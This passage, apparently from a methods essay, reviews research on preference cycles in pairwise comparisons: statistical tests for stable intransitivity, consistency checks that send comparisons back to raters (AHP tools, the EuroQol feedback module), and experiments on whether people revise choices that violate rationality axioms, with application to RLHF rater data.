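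They also counted the circular triads across each student's 20 passes through the questions. The student with the significant violations had 29 in one set and 46 in the other. Another student had 49 in the second set without violating any inequality. Choosing by coin toss would have produced about 50, so this student may have had no firm preference among those gambles. The number of circular triads therefore does not show whether a cycle is stable.

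The near absence of significant violations would mean little if the test rarely detected real ones. To check this, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate the inequalities. With 20 repetitions per pair, the test detected the violation in 76.6% of them. Many of the simulated violations were probably large, though, so the test may be less sensitive to the mild cycles one would expect in people.

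A person with intransitive preferences can also pass the test. If she followed a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half, every probability would be 0.5, and so would the sum. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer the simpler explanation.

Someone with transitive preferences can still fail the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person with the fixed order A, B, C who errs 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on A and C. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which violates the inequality. With a fixed order, this happens only if the error rate for A and C exceeds the other two error rates combined. That should be uncommon when the options differ in a single quality, but it is more plausible when A and C differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare.

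### Estimating errors from repeated answers

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, uses a true-and-error model, which treats errors separately from preferences. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so if she answers the same question differently the second time, one of the answers is an error. With error rate $e$, she reverses her answer with probability

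$$2e(1-e)$$

Suppose that 100 people answer a question twice, 20 of them change their answer, and 75% choose A each time. This 20% reversal rate implies an error rate of 11.3%. Correcting for errors raises the estimated share who truly prefer A from 75% to 82%. If every pair has the same error rate, errors alone produce cycles at exactly half the reversal rate. So if raters change 18% of their answers when asked again, errors alone would be expected to produce cycles in 9% of triads.

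For a triad, the model estimates the share of people who hold each of the eight possible patterns of preference, two of which are cycles. Birnbaum tested it with gambles that paid one of three equally likely prizes, depending on the colour of a marble. In one triad, X paid $15, $15 or $3, Y always paid $10, and Z paid $27, $5 or $5, with the colours in the same order. Anyone who always takes the gamble that pays more for two of the three colours will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is the same kind of cycle that the rater who counts criteria produces.

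The 220 students in the main analysis answered the questions for four such triads four times, twice in each of two blocks. On the first pass in each block, 155 of 1,760 triads were cycles, or 8.8%. Birnbaum could have learned little from a single pass about whether these cycles were stable, since error rates of about 10% predict almost exactly that number. The same cycle appeared again on the second pass in only 41 triads. Errors alone should have produced about ten repeats, so a few of the students probably had stable cycles. The true rate of intransitive preferences estimated with the model is about 3%, with roughly 1% following the cycle that comes from counting colours and 2% the reverse.

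The model gave higher estimates for other experiments, with 18% for data that Butler and Pogrebna published in 2018 and 14% for an earlier study by Birnbaum, in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. Some participants in Birnbaum's study developed cycles only after many sessions. Birnbaum regards 3% as too small an effect to build a general theory of decision making on. Even at that rate, a company with thousands of raters would have a fair number with stable cycles.

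Poor consistency is not a sign of a stable cycle. Birnbaum analysed another 40 students separately because they often contradicted themselves within a block. Their estimated error rates were between 25% and 50%, and fitting the model showed practically no true cycles among them.

A stable choice can still be a mistake. Birnbaum also offered a choice between a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8 and a certain $8. The gamble never pays less than $8, yet he estimated that 18% of the students systematically preferred the certain $8. They may have got into the habit of looking for the safe option, a workable strategy for most of the other questions. Birnbaum therefore warns that "true" in his model means systematic, not correct, and that people might change such a choice if someone pointed out the problem.

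### Using response times

People take longer over close decisions, and they also make more errors in them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution of errors. If someone's choices of B over A are rare and slow, they are probably errors. Let $p(A,B)$ be the share of trials in which she chooses A over B, and $F_{AB}(t)$ the share of those choices that she makes within time $t$. The data reveal a preference for A if

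$$p(A,B)\,F_{AB}(t)\ge p(B,A)\,F_{BA}(t)\quad\text{for every } t$$

By any deadline the analyst sets, the person choosing has picked A at least as often as B. When the data reveal a preference for every pair in a cycle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the cycle a revealed transitivity violation.

They applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people answered 20 questions 12 times under each of four conditions. In the second, 30 people answered ten questions 20 times in a brain scanner. In the 2024 version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work through two participants from the second experiment:

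| Participant | Majority choices | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | $500 gamble over $475, $475 over $450, $450 over $500 | 55%, 80%, 60% | inconclusive |
| 27 | $400 gamble over $425, $425 over $450, $450 over $400 | 65%, 90%, 60% | revealed cycle |

Both participants violate weak stochastic transitivity. For participant 26, the condition on response times fails for the last pair, so her cycle could be due to errors. For participant 27, the condition holds for all three pairs. The triangle inequality distinguishes the two participants in the same way, with a sum of 0.95 for participant 26 and 1.15 for participant 27.

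On average, 19% of a participant's violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment were revealed cycles, and 40% in the second. The rest are undecided, because the method can miss a preference that exists. These figures are hard to compare with Birnbaum's 3% because they are shares of the apparent violations only, which made up about 21% of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Multiplying the averages gives a very rough estimate that 4% and 6% of all possible cycles were revealed violations, which is not so far from Birnbaum's estimate.

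Many of the revealed cycles came from a series of small trade-offs. In the most common three-gamble cycle in the first experiment, people twice gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the whole improvement to get the money back. A common cycle in the second experiment ran the other way, with three small steps towards a larger prize and one large step back to a better chance.

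I think Alós-Ferrer and colleagues go too far when they say their results settle the debate because no model with transitive preferences and random errors could produce a revealed cycle. Their proof treats the choice shares and response times as known, but an experiment only estimates them. Participant 27's 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 flips about a quarter of the time. The proof also requires errors to average to zero and stronger preferences to produce faster choices, so a rater who quickly clicks the longer answer out of habit would appear to have a clear preference for it.

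### How many repetitions are enough

A single pass through a triad cannot establish that a cycle is stable. How much evidence each further pass adds depends on the alternative explanation. The table gives the chance that a rater with no intransitive preference produces the same cycle on every pass. In the last column, her order is always transitive but changes from one comparison to the next. The mixture of orders is the one from the adviser example, which is the most likely to produce a cycle.

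| Passes | Fixed order, 10% errors | Coin tosses | Changing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

A cycle that appears on two passes may still be random error, even though error produces one only 0.7% of the time, because stable cycles are also rare. Suppose that 3% of raters have a stable cycle in a given triad, as Birnbaum's estimate suggests, that the rest have a fixed order, and that every rater errs 10% of the time. Only about 20% of the cycles on a single pass would then be stable. The share rises to about 71% for cycles that appear twice and about 96% for those that appear three times.

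Three passes with the same cycle therefore seem a reasonable minimum for calling it stable. For three options, that means nine comparisons, all of which must fit the cycle. If some choices don't fit, the rater needs to complete more passes. To rule out a changing order at the 5% level, at least 14 of 15 choices must fit the cycle over five passes, or at least 47 of 60 over 20 passes. These thresholds apply to a single cycle chosen in advance. An analyst who searches thousands of triads will find some that meet the threshold by chance, and should require more repetitions or a stricter threshold.

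The calculations also assume that each answer is independent of the earlier ones. If a rater remembers her earlier choice and repeats it, an initial error will look like a stable preference. Regenwetter and colleagues reduced this risk by putting at least five other questions from the same set, along with unrelated gambles, between repetitions of a pair. They also varied which side of the screen each gamble appeared on, so that a habit of clicking on the left would not look like a preference for one gamble.

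When raters rarely see the same question twice, as in the widely used RLHF data sets, analysts cannot tell whether a particular cycle is stable. If they can estimate the error rate from a small sample of repeated comparisons, they can still check whether the data contain more cycles than random error alone would produce.

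## Sending a comparison back to the rater

Asking a rater to repeat every comparison doubles her work, so in a consistency check the analyst usually sends back only the comparisons that seem to conflict with the rest. The analyst needs a rule for choosing them.

### Choosing the comparison

For ratio judgments, the analyst can divide each stated ratio by the ratio of the final weights, which gives the deviations behind the CI. The analyst then sends back to the rater the judgment whose ratio is too high or too low by the largest factor.

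A five-option matrix from Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, shows how much can depend on this choice. Its CR is 0.07, and these are the three judgments that fit worst:

| Judgment | Stated ratio | Ratio of the weights | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over a | 2 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| b over e | 1 | 2.06 | 2.1 |
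| a over e | 4 | 2.24 | 1.8 |

The other seven are off by a factor of 1.2 at most. The three judgments are that b beats a, a beats e, and e equals b, which is a cycle if ties count. The rule selects the judgment on a and b, but only narrowly. If the rater changes it to a tie, a comes first, with a weight of 0.39 against 0.26 for b. If the analyst asks about b and e instead, and the rater decides that b is twice as good, b comes first, with 0.35 against 0.33 for a. Either change lowers the CR to about 0.04 or less. The remaining judgments don't settle which answer to change, because, for both pairs, every indirect comparison through a third option contradicts the rater's original answer.

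When the rater has only said which option is better, the analyst can count how many circular triads each comparison belongs to. If the rater prefers X to Y, every option that loses to Y but beats X forms a circular triad with them. Suppose she compares four chatbot answers and prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D, and D to A. These preferences contain two circular triads, (A, B, D) and (A, C, D).

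| Comparison | Circular triads it belongs to |
|---|---|
| D over A | 2 |
| A over B | 1 |
| B over D | 1 |
| A over C | 1 |
| C over D | 1 |
| B over C | 0 |

The rater compares A and D again. If she reverses her preference for D, her judgments fit the ranking A, B, C, D. No other single reversal would remove both cycles.

She may still have meant what she said about D and A. If her true order is B, D, A, C, she made two mistakes, on A and B and on C and D. If all orders are equally likely beforehand and she errs 10% of the time on every pair, the order A, B, C, D is nine times as likely, because it requires only one mistake. But that mistake would be about the first and last answers in the ranking, which she should find easiest to tell apart. If she errs only 1% of the time on the first and last answers, and 10% of the time on answers two places apart, B, D, A, C becomes slightly more likely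 than A, B, C, D.

Counting how many circular triads each comparison belongs to does not help when a triad is isolated. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three comparisons belong to the same single triad, so their counts are equal. The three answers don't show which one is wrong. Reversing C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first, so an analyst who sends back just one comparison is also choosing which option can win. A fourth option may not help either. If there are no ties and only one circular triad among the four options, the fourth must either beat all three or lose to all three, so it does not distinguish between A, B and C.

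Stated preference strengths don't solve the problem. With three options, all three judgments deviate from the weights by the same factor ($t$ or $1/t$, from the CR shortcut), so the deviations don't show which judgment to send back.

Even in a larger matrix, the judgment that fits worst may be the most accurate one. In *Comparison Accuracy*, Wedley (2014) analysed experiments in which 69 people compared five distances, five probabilities and five amounts of rainfall whose true values were known. The average CR was 0.067 for distances and 0.080 for rainfall, but the proportional error in the weights was about seven times as large for rainfall. The correlation between CR and error was 0.81 for the distance matrices but only 0.03 for the rainfall matrices. People with a mistaken idea of a climate can make errors that are consistent with each other, and a check would then flag a correct answer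 because it doesn't fit the rest.

Comparisons with the smallest item also tended to be the most accurate, for reasons Wedley could not explain. Weights from just those four comparisons had the smallest absolute error, or tied for it, in 81 of the 207 matrices, compared with 18 for weights from all ten. A rule that measures every judgment against the overall weights does not account for these differences in accuracy.

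### Checking during entry

A program can also look for conflicts while the rater is still answering. Comparing five options in pairs takes ten comparisons, but any four that connect all the options are enough to work out the other six. If earlier judgments imply a value for a new one, Ishizaka and Siraj's program multiplies those judgments to find the value and compares it with the rater's answer. Otherwise, it accepts the answer unchecked.

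Suppose a rater has judged A to be worth 2 times B and 6 times C. B should then be worth 3 times C, but she enters 5. With a tolerance of 20%, an answer of 5 is compatible with implied values from 4 to 6. The implied value of 3 is outside that range, so the program reports a conflict and proposes 3 as the answer. She can accept the proposal, or keep the 5 and change one of her earlier answers. Raising A over C from 6 to 8 is just enough, because the implied value becomes 4. The program shows her how each option would affect the rest of the matrix, but she cannot continue without changing at least one of the three answers.

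The 20% is only an illustration. To find suitable tolerances, Ishizaka and Siraj simulated thousands of matrices for each size from three to nine options, and chose the tolerance at which three-quarters of the matrices of that size had a CR below 0.10. This tolerance falls from 63.2% for three options to 55.3% for nine. They did not test the program on people.

The tolerance is a percentage of the number the rater enters, so the program can accept one answer and block another that means the same thing. Suppose the tolerance is 60% and her earlier answers imply that A is worth 4 times B. If she says that A is worth 2 times B, the program blocks the answer, because 4 is not within 60% of 2. If she says that B is worth half of A, the program accepts it, because the implied value, 1/4, is within 60% of 1/2.

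A strict cycle can also go undetected during entry. Suppose a rater first judges D equal to A, to B and to C, which implies that A, B and C are equal. She then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, entering a 2 each time. If the program derives each implied value from the first three judgments, as in the worked examples, it gets 1 each time, which is within the tolerance for an answer of 2. The finished matrix contains a cycle and has a CR of about 0.14, so a check at the end would have rejected it. Ishizaka and Siraj recommend a tolerance of at most 50% for answers of 2, to avoid conflicts in direction, but even that range includes 1. They leave conflicts of this kind for separate study.

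A more basic problem is that the earliest judgments become the standard for the later ones. Suppose a rater believes that A is worth 2 times B and 6 times C, but enters 2 for A over C by mistake. When she then correctly enters 3 for B over C, the program flags this and suggests 1, the value her earlier answers imply. If she accepts the suggestion, the matrix is perfectly consistent but contains two wrong answers instead of one.

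If the program checks for conflicts while the rater is entering her answers, she may still remember why she gave conflicting ones. But once the program has made her answers agree, a low consistency ratio (CR) no longer measures how consistent she was.

### Checking after entry

When the check comes at the end, the analyst can use the complete set of original answers to choose which comparison to send back. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) presented a procedure of this type in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* at that year's AHP symposium. Their 31 participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, and then the distances from Portsmouth to five British cities.

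After each set of ten comparisons, a spreadsheet calculated the CR. If it was below 10%, the participant had no comparisons to reconsider. Otherwise the procedure, which follows a 2003 paper by Saaty, ran like this:

1. The spreadsheet calculates how far each judgment is from the ratio of the weights.
2. The analyst asks whether the participant wants to revise the most inconsistent judgment.
3. If she declines, the analyst asks about the next most inconsistent one.
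4. If she revises a judgment, the spreadsheet recalculates everything, and the process starts again unless the CR is now below 10%.
5. The process ends when the CR falls below 10% or the participant does not want to revise any judgment.

At the end, each participant saw her original ranking, her revised ranking and one corrected by a program. Without knowing which was which, she chose the one that represented her best.

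Consistency improved for 22 of the 31 participants in the travel task and 18 in the distance task. The others either met the limit from the start or declined to make any changes. This shows that participants could lower their CR with this procedure, but not that their revised answers were closer to what they thought.

The procedure leaves the decision to the participant but puts some pressure on her to revise. If she stands by all ten answers, she may have to say no ten times, while a few revisions could end the questioning much sooner. The process stops at a CR of 10%, so this limit also becomes a target, and a participant with a lower CR gets no chance to reconsider. For example, a participant whose matrix has a CR of 0.07 would never learn about the cycle among a, b and e.

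Ishizaka and Siraj also criticize checks made after entry because raters may change an answer under pressure from the software and don't learn why their answers conflict. Their own program explains the conflict, but it puts more pressure on raters, who must change something before they can continue.

### The EuroQol feedback module

Health economists have tried returning answers to raters on a much larger scale. The EuroQol Group publishes the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes a person's health in five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, each with five levels of severity. To value the health states it describes, researchers interview members of the public. Each respondent considers ten states and says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in each. An answer of seven years gives a value of 0.7. States the respondent considers worse than death get negative values,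 down to −1.

These answers cannot form a cycle, because each state gets a number. Researchers instead look for a logical inconsistency, in which one state gets a lower value than another despite being better in at least one dimension and worse in none.

After the ten questions, the respondent sees a feedback module, which Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*. It lists the ten states in the order her answers imply, from best to worst, with ties side by side. She clicks on any state she thinks is in the wrong place. The module does not point out the inconsistencies.

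The researchers then drop the flagged answers, and respondents do not revise them. EuroQol's own papers agree on this. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* (Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner, 2017) states that answers "could only be flagged and not re-valued". Stolk and colleagues confirm that nobody tries to obtain new values. In *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States*, Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2017) likewise gave respondents in Hong Kong no option to revalue a flagged state.

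In every sample, fewer respondents had inconsistent answers after the flagged answers were removed. The table also includes two experiments by Wong, Shah and colleagues, from *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module on the Improvement of Time*. The percentages in the last row come from adding up respondent counts in the Hong Kong valuation study.

| Sample | Respondents | With inconsistent answers before | After |
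|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 100 | 13% | 6% |
| Netherlands | 404 | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Hong Kong, experiment | 403 | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Hong Kong, valuation study | 1,014 | 28% | 19% |

Some reduction is inevitable, since deleting answers can only remove inconsistencies. In the German sample, 40 of the 100 respondents together removed 67 of the 1,000 answers. Deleting 67 answers at random would have broken up about 13% of the inconsistent pairs, but the share of inconsistent answers halved, from 1.4% to 0.7%, so the respondents must have found many of the conflicts themselves.

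They also missed many, and removed answers that involved no logical conflict. In the Hong Kong valuation study, 287 people had at least one inconsistency. Of these, 140 flagged nothing, 55 flagged something but still had an inconsistency afterwards, and 92 cleared all of theirs. Another 193 people flagged answers although they had no inconsistency to begin with. They made up more than half of the 340 people who used the module to remove anything. (The paper says that 84% of those 340 removed their inconsistencies, but that figure includes the 193 who had none.)

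A respondent can have good reason to flag an answer that breaks no rule. For example, she may have ranked severe pain above severe depression by mistake, which no logical test could detect. But some people may flag an answer because they changed their minds or because the screen prompts them to. The module doesn't record a new value, which would help distinguish these cases.

Dropping the flagged answers had little effect on the values that Wong and colleagues estimated for most health states, though the estimate for the worst state fell from −0.80 to −0.86. Their model also fitted slightly better without the flagged answers, but this is weak evidence of better data, because removing unusual answers often improves a model's fit. The people who flagged answers were younger and better educated on average, and 19% of them had personal experience of serious illness, compared with 29% of those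 who flagged nothing. The module therefore gives some groups more influence than others over which answers remain.

Better interviewing may reduce inconsistency more than the feedback module does. According to Stolk and colleagues, roughly 20% of respondents in the first national studies gave at least one health state a lower value than the worst state. EuroQol then added practice questions, a prompt to confirm each answer and regular checks on the interviewers. In the German study, which had these improvements, 6% did so before the feedback module and about 1% after it. The comparison is only rough because the German respondents were unusually young and well educated.

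### How the screen can push a rater

The three procedures differ in what they show a rater and what they let her do:

| Procedure | What the rater sees | Suggested answer | Can she leave the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishizaka and Siraj | her new answer and what her earlier ones imply | yes | no |
| Antoniades and Ishizaka | one comparison at a time | no | yes, by declining each time |
| EuroQol feedback module | the whole ranking | no | yes, by flagging nothing |

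A rater who is shown only one comparison again is likely to conclude that she got that one wrong. This may be a reasonable hint when the comparison is in several circular triads, but it is misleading in an isolated triad, where all three answers are equally suspect. Showing her the whole cycle avoids this problem, as long as the order on the screen does not make one answer look like the mistake. With many options, there may be too many cycles to show, in which case the analyst has to select some.

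Showing the rater a complete ranking, as EuroQol does, is less suitable for a cycle. No ranking fits all the answers in a cycle, so the analyst would have to break it somewhere first. The rater might then approve an order that came from the analyst's choice rather than her own answers.

A suggested value makes the task easier, but the rater may accept it without thinking again, and it can look more authoritative than it is. The 3 suggested by Ishizaka and Siraj's program is only the product of her earlier answers, which may be the mistaken ones. The program could instead explain the conflict without suggesting a solution. It could show her that her first two answers imply 3 and that she entered 5, then let her change any of the three answers or none.

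*Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) proposes using a language model for such explanations. They reviewed 24 recent articles on consistency and found that most of the methods correct matrices automatically without giving reasons, and that researchers rarely measure user satisfaction or effort. They want the language model to explain both the conflict and the basis for a proposed correction. A good explanation could help a rater who has misunderstood the scale. But a fluent argument for a particular correction may be harder to resist than a bare number, so it would be safer to have the model explain the conflict without suggesting a correction.

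Requiring raters to change an answer lowers the measured inconsistency the most, but it is the hardest option to justify. A rater who made a slip can fix it, but one who is torn between accuracy and brevity has to report a preference she doesn't have. Her changed answer then looks the same in the data as a corrected slip. If raters may leave the conflict in place, doing so should take no more effort than changing an answer, and a single click should cover the whole cycle. A rater who has to decline repeatedly, or explain herself each time, may change an answer just to finish.

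A rater who can delete an answer but not revise it doesn't have to invent a new one, but she also can't correct a slip. One German respondent was glad to be able to make corrections, although the module could only delete answers. Deletion is also less neutral for pairwise comparisons than for health values. If a rater has a cycle and flags C over A, the remaining answers, A over B and B over C, rank A first and C last, so deleting the flagged answer has the same effect on the ranking as reversing it.

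A fair screen for the rater who compared three answers about a wine stain would show her three choices in random order, explain that together they leave no best answer, and let her change any of them or keep them all. The company should save her original choices along with any changes. It could also ask her to review a few triads that contain no cycle, without suggesting that they do. If she changes her choices just as often in those, her revisions after a cycle are probably a response to being asked again rather than to the conflict.

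## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Economists have tested screens that let people change any or none of their conflicting choices, mostly with lotteries for real money. They wanted to settle an old argument about why people break the basic rules, or axioms, of rational choice theory, such as transitivity. If people change their choices once they see the conflict, the original choices look like errors. If they keep them, they may never have wanted to follow the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed one of his own choices.

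### Choosing a rule, breaking it and reconsidering

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this question with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding the axiom and what her choices imply, so they first had to find out which axioms each person wanted to follow.

Participants saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chooses black over grey and grey over white automatically gets black over white. For each rule and its opposite, participants decided whether to let it determine such choices or to choose for themselves. The reversed transitivity rule gives the same person white over black, which completes a cycle. Six meaningless rules made the pairs of opposites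 harder to notice.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries with known prizes and probabilities. The experimenters picked questions on which people in earlier studies had often broken the axioms.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their own lottery choices, with a neutral explanation of what the rule would have given them instead. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Each participant was paid for one decision from the whole experiment, picked by a roll of the dice. It could be an original or a revised choice, so a careless revision could cost them money.

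Most participants (83%) chose transitivity as a rule to follow, but 43% of those then broke it. Wanting to follow a rule does not seem to help people follow it. Across all six axioms, people who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time and people who had not chosen it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who had chosen transitivity as a rule violated it 41 times. They revised their choices to fit the rule in 66% of these cases, left the violation unchanged in 17% and dropped the rule in 5%. In the remaining 12%, they made some other change, which usually left a conflict.

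In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck show that 32 of these 41 violations came from a price list, a series of choices between one lottery and different sure amounts, rather than from cycles among three lotteries. The lottery paid $25 with 75% probability and $5 otherwise, and the sure amounts ran from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents. Participants answered the six questions separately, in random order. Someone who takes the lottery over $15 but takes $14.50 over the lottery has made a cycle, assuming she prefers $15 to $14.50.

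| Rule and task | Violations | Revised to fit | Left unchanged | Dropped the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, price list | 32 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Transitivity, three lotteries | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reversed rule, three lotteries | 22 | 0 | 5 | 11 | 6 |

Many of the price-list violations probably come from near-ties. A person who values the lottery at about $15 has little reason to prefer either option, and once she sees her answers together, she can easily tell that refusing $15 and accepting $14.50 makes no sense. Cycles among three lotteries were rare. About 91 people had chosen the rule and each faced two such triads, so the nine cycles were about 5% of the total. Slips alone would produce that many if people got about one comparison in twenty wrong.

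Only 11% of participants, about 12 people, chose the reversed rule. They usually ranked the three lotteries in a transitive order, so their choices conflicted with the rule 22 times. To comply, they would have had to change that order into a cycle. According to the article, nobody did, and in half the cases they dropped the rule. The appendix, however, lists three of the 22 cases as revised to fit the rule. The article's figure of zero is probably close to the truth, because in a separate treatment, where choosing for oneself cost $1, nobody revised their choices to fit the reversed rule in any of 47 cases.

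The contrast between 66% and zero still overstates the difference, because it compares two different tasks. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask anyone to reconcile the reversed rule with the price list, because they saw no way to explain how to make a price list completely intransitive. On the three-lottery questions alone, people revised five of nine violations to fit transitivity and at most three of 22 to fit its opposite. The difference is still clear, but it rests on very few people.

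### Other reasons to revise

A participant may change her choices because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reversed rules mainly to test for this. If people obeyed whatever rule they were shown, they would have revised towards the reversed rules as often as towards the axioms. Across all six axioms, participants who resolved a conflict with an axiom changed their lottery choices, rather than dropping the axiom, 79% of the time. For conflicts with the reversed rules, they did so 36% of the time. People who had chosen both an axiom and its reversed rule also favoured the axiom.

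The reversed rules are an incomplete test, however, because a participant who wants to please can probably guess which of two opposite rules an economist would approve of. The instructions may have made this easier by saying that participants "probably wouldn't want to select" one of the example rules and that "many people would find" another desirable. In *Reconsidering risk aversion* (2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball raise the related objection that presenting an axiom as a simple, plausible rule gives people a reason to follow it, while nothing in the experiment gives them a reason to reject it.

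Some evidence suggests that people cared about the revisions for their own sake. Before the last stage, participants could choose between receiving $1 and being paid for their reconsidered choices. For at least one axiom, 46% preferred to give up the dollar. The amount was small and the decision was unlikely to count, but politeness alone would not explain the result very well.

The reversed rule also fails to control for simple changes of mind, because removing a cycle is much easier than creating one. With three options, changing any single choice breaks a cycle, but a consistent ranking becomes a cycle only if the choice between its top and bottom options changes.

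Nielsen and Rehbeck's data allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. They asked two questions twice, and people who had said they wanted to be consistent changed their answer about 28% of the time. If participants had answered all three questions in a triad afresh, with the same chance of changing each answer, they would have removed about 60% of cycles and turned about 20% of transitive orders into cycles. These figures are probably too high for most triads, because the repeated questions were deliberately chosen to be close calls and the reconciliation screen still showed the original choices. But even people with no view about transitivity would revise towards it more often than away from it.

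The price list is better evidence that participants corrected their answers deliberately. When a participant's six answers conflict, at most two of the six possible single changes remove the conflict, so random changes would usually fail. Yet participants resolved 22 of 32 violations by revising their answers. They seem to have understood what was wrong, at least in a task where everyone agrees that more money is better.

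Fatigue works in the opposite direction, making people leave conflicts they might otherwise resolve. Participants had six conflicts to review on average, and some had up to 22. They left 31% of the first conflicts for each axiom unchanged and 40% of the last ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the treatment where choosing for oneself cost $1, people chose more rules and therefore had more conflicts to review. The share left unchanged in that treatment rose from 33% of the first conflicts to 65% of the last, which is harder to attribute to chance. An unchanged choice may therefore reflect only fatigue.

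A shorter online experiment with 500 people suggests that some revisions are mostly compliance. It tested independence, the axiom that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. Participants could ask for choices that followed a given rule, without working out which of their own to change. They revised 31% of their violations of independence to fit the axiom, and the same share of their violations of the opposite rule to fit that rule.

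Participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their lottery choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. People who revised their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped it. Quick revisions could reflect a strong preference for the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, but they could also reflect little thought.

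Finally, some people may want to be consistent without thinking that any particular choice was wrong. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were the hardest for her, and that she had switched them all to what the rule would pick. Nielsen and Rehbeck would count her original choices as mistakes, but her comment suggests that she had been torn between the options and used the rule to decide. If so, her revised choices are consistent but do not show that she had resolved the conflict between her reasons.

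### A reanalysis and a new experiment

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reran the original analysis and got the same results, but pointed out two problems with the statistics. The original tests treated several choices by one person as if they came from different people, and axioms with more questions had more influence on the totals. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations each person had removed by changing their lottery choices, and compared the axioms one at a time.

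People revised to fit the axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A when only A and B are available. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for the other four, including the separate independence axiom.

They suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms more readily because they can see what went wrong. Three of the four axioms without a clear effect involve mixtures of lotteries or a comparison of whole sets of probabilities, which are harder to follow. The fourth, giving the same answer to the same question twice, doesn't fit this explanation because it is very simple. But only 5% of participants had chosen its opposite, so there was almost nothing to compare it with.

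The same mismatch between the tasks affects the result for transitivity, since most violations of the axiom came from the price list and all violations of its opposite came from the three-lottery questions. Bayle and colleagues also note that one option in those three-lottery questions was clearly better on average, so a cycle there was probably due to inattention. If they are right, people's willingness to correct these cycles is weak evidence of how people would treat a cycle caused by a real conflict between reasons.

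Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, but it tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it adds no direct evidence about cycles. They left out transitivity because so few people had chosen its opposite and then broken it that a comparison would have been difficult.

The setting can greatly affect how many inconsistencies people remove. In the original laboratory data, people who had chosen independence of irrelevant alternatives as a rule and broken it removed 71% of their violations on average. Participants in the new experiment removed only 21%, compared with 7% of their violations of the opposite rule. That difference was still statistically significant, but about half of the participants had also chosen the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Many of them had probably not read the rules very carefully. Paid raters who work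 quickly at home may be more like this group than like students in a laboratory.

### An experiment in which most people kept their cycles

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran their experiment in Bonn with 349 people, most of them undergraduates, and tested four axioms. They changed the original design in several ways:

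- They removed the reversed and meaningless rules, which could have made the real axioms look better by comparison.
- They called each axiom a "choice assistant" rather than a rule.
- For 237 participants, they showed what both lotteries would pay for each possible draw, so that someone who wanted to avoid regret could see a reason to break an axiom.
- They let participants review all their choices, whether or not they conflicted with anything, and showed the choices for each axiom together.

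They also counted the results differently. A violation counted as a mistake if the person's final choices fitted the axiom and she ended up wanting the assistant. It counted as intentional if her final choices still broke the axiom and she ended up not wanting the assistant. They ignored what she had said about the assistant at the start. They put all other combinations in a third category because these were hard to interpret. Across the four axioms, about 70% of the interpretable violations were intentional.

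For transitivity, 68% of the 237 participants wanted the assistant at first, and 28% made at least one cycle in two triads. Herweg and colleagues class 73% of the interpretable violations as intentional. Their percentages imply that 30 people violated transitivity intentionally and 11 did so by mistake. Another 26 people made a cycle but fit neither group, for instance because they kept it but still wanted the assistant. Intentional violations were therefore a little under half of all the original violations.

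The way the lotteries appeared on the screen doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments. Herweg and colleagues showed the same lotteries to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, without matching the outcomes, and the intentional share for transitivity was 83%.

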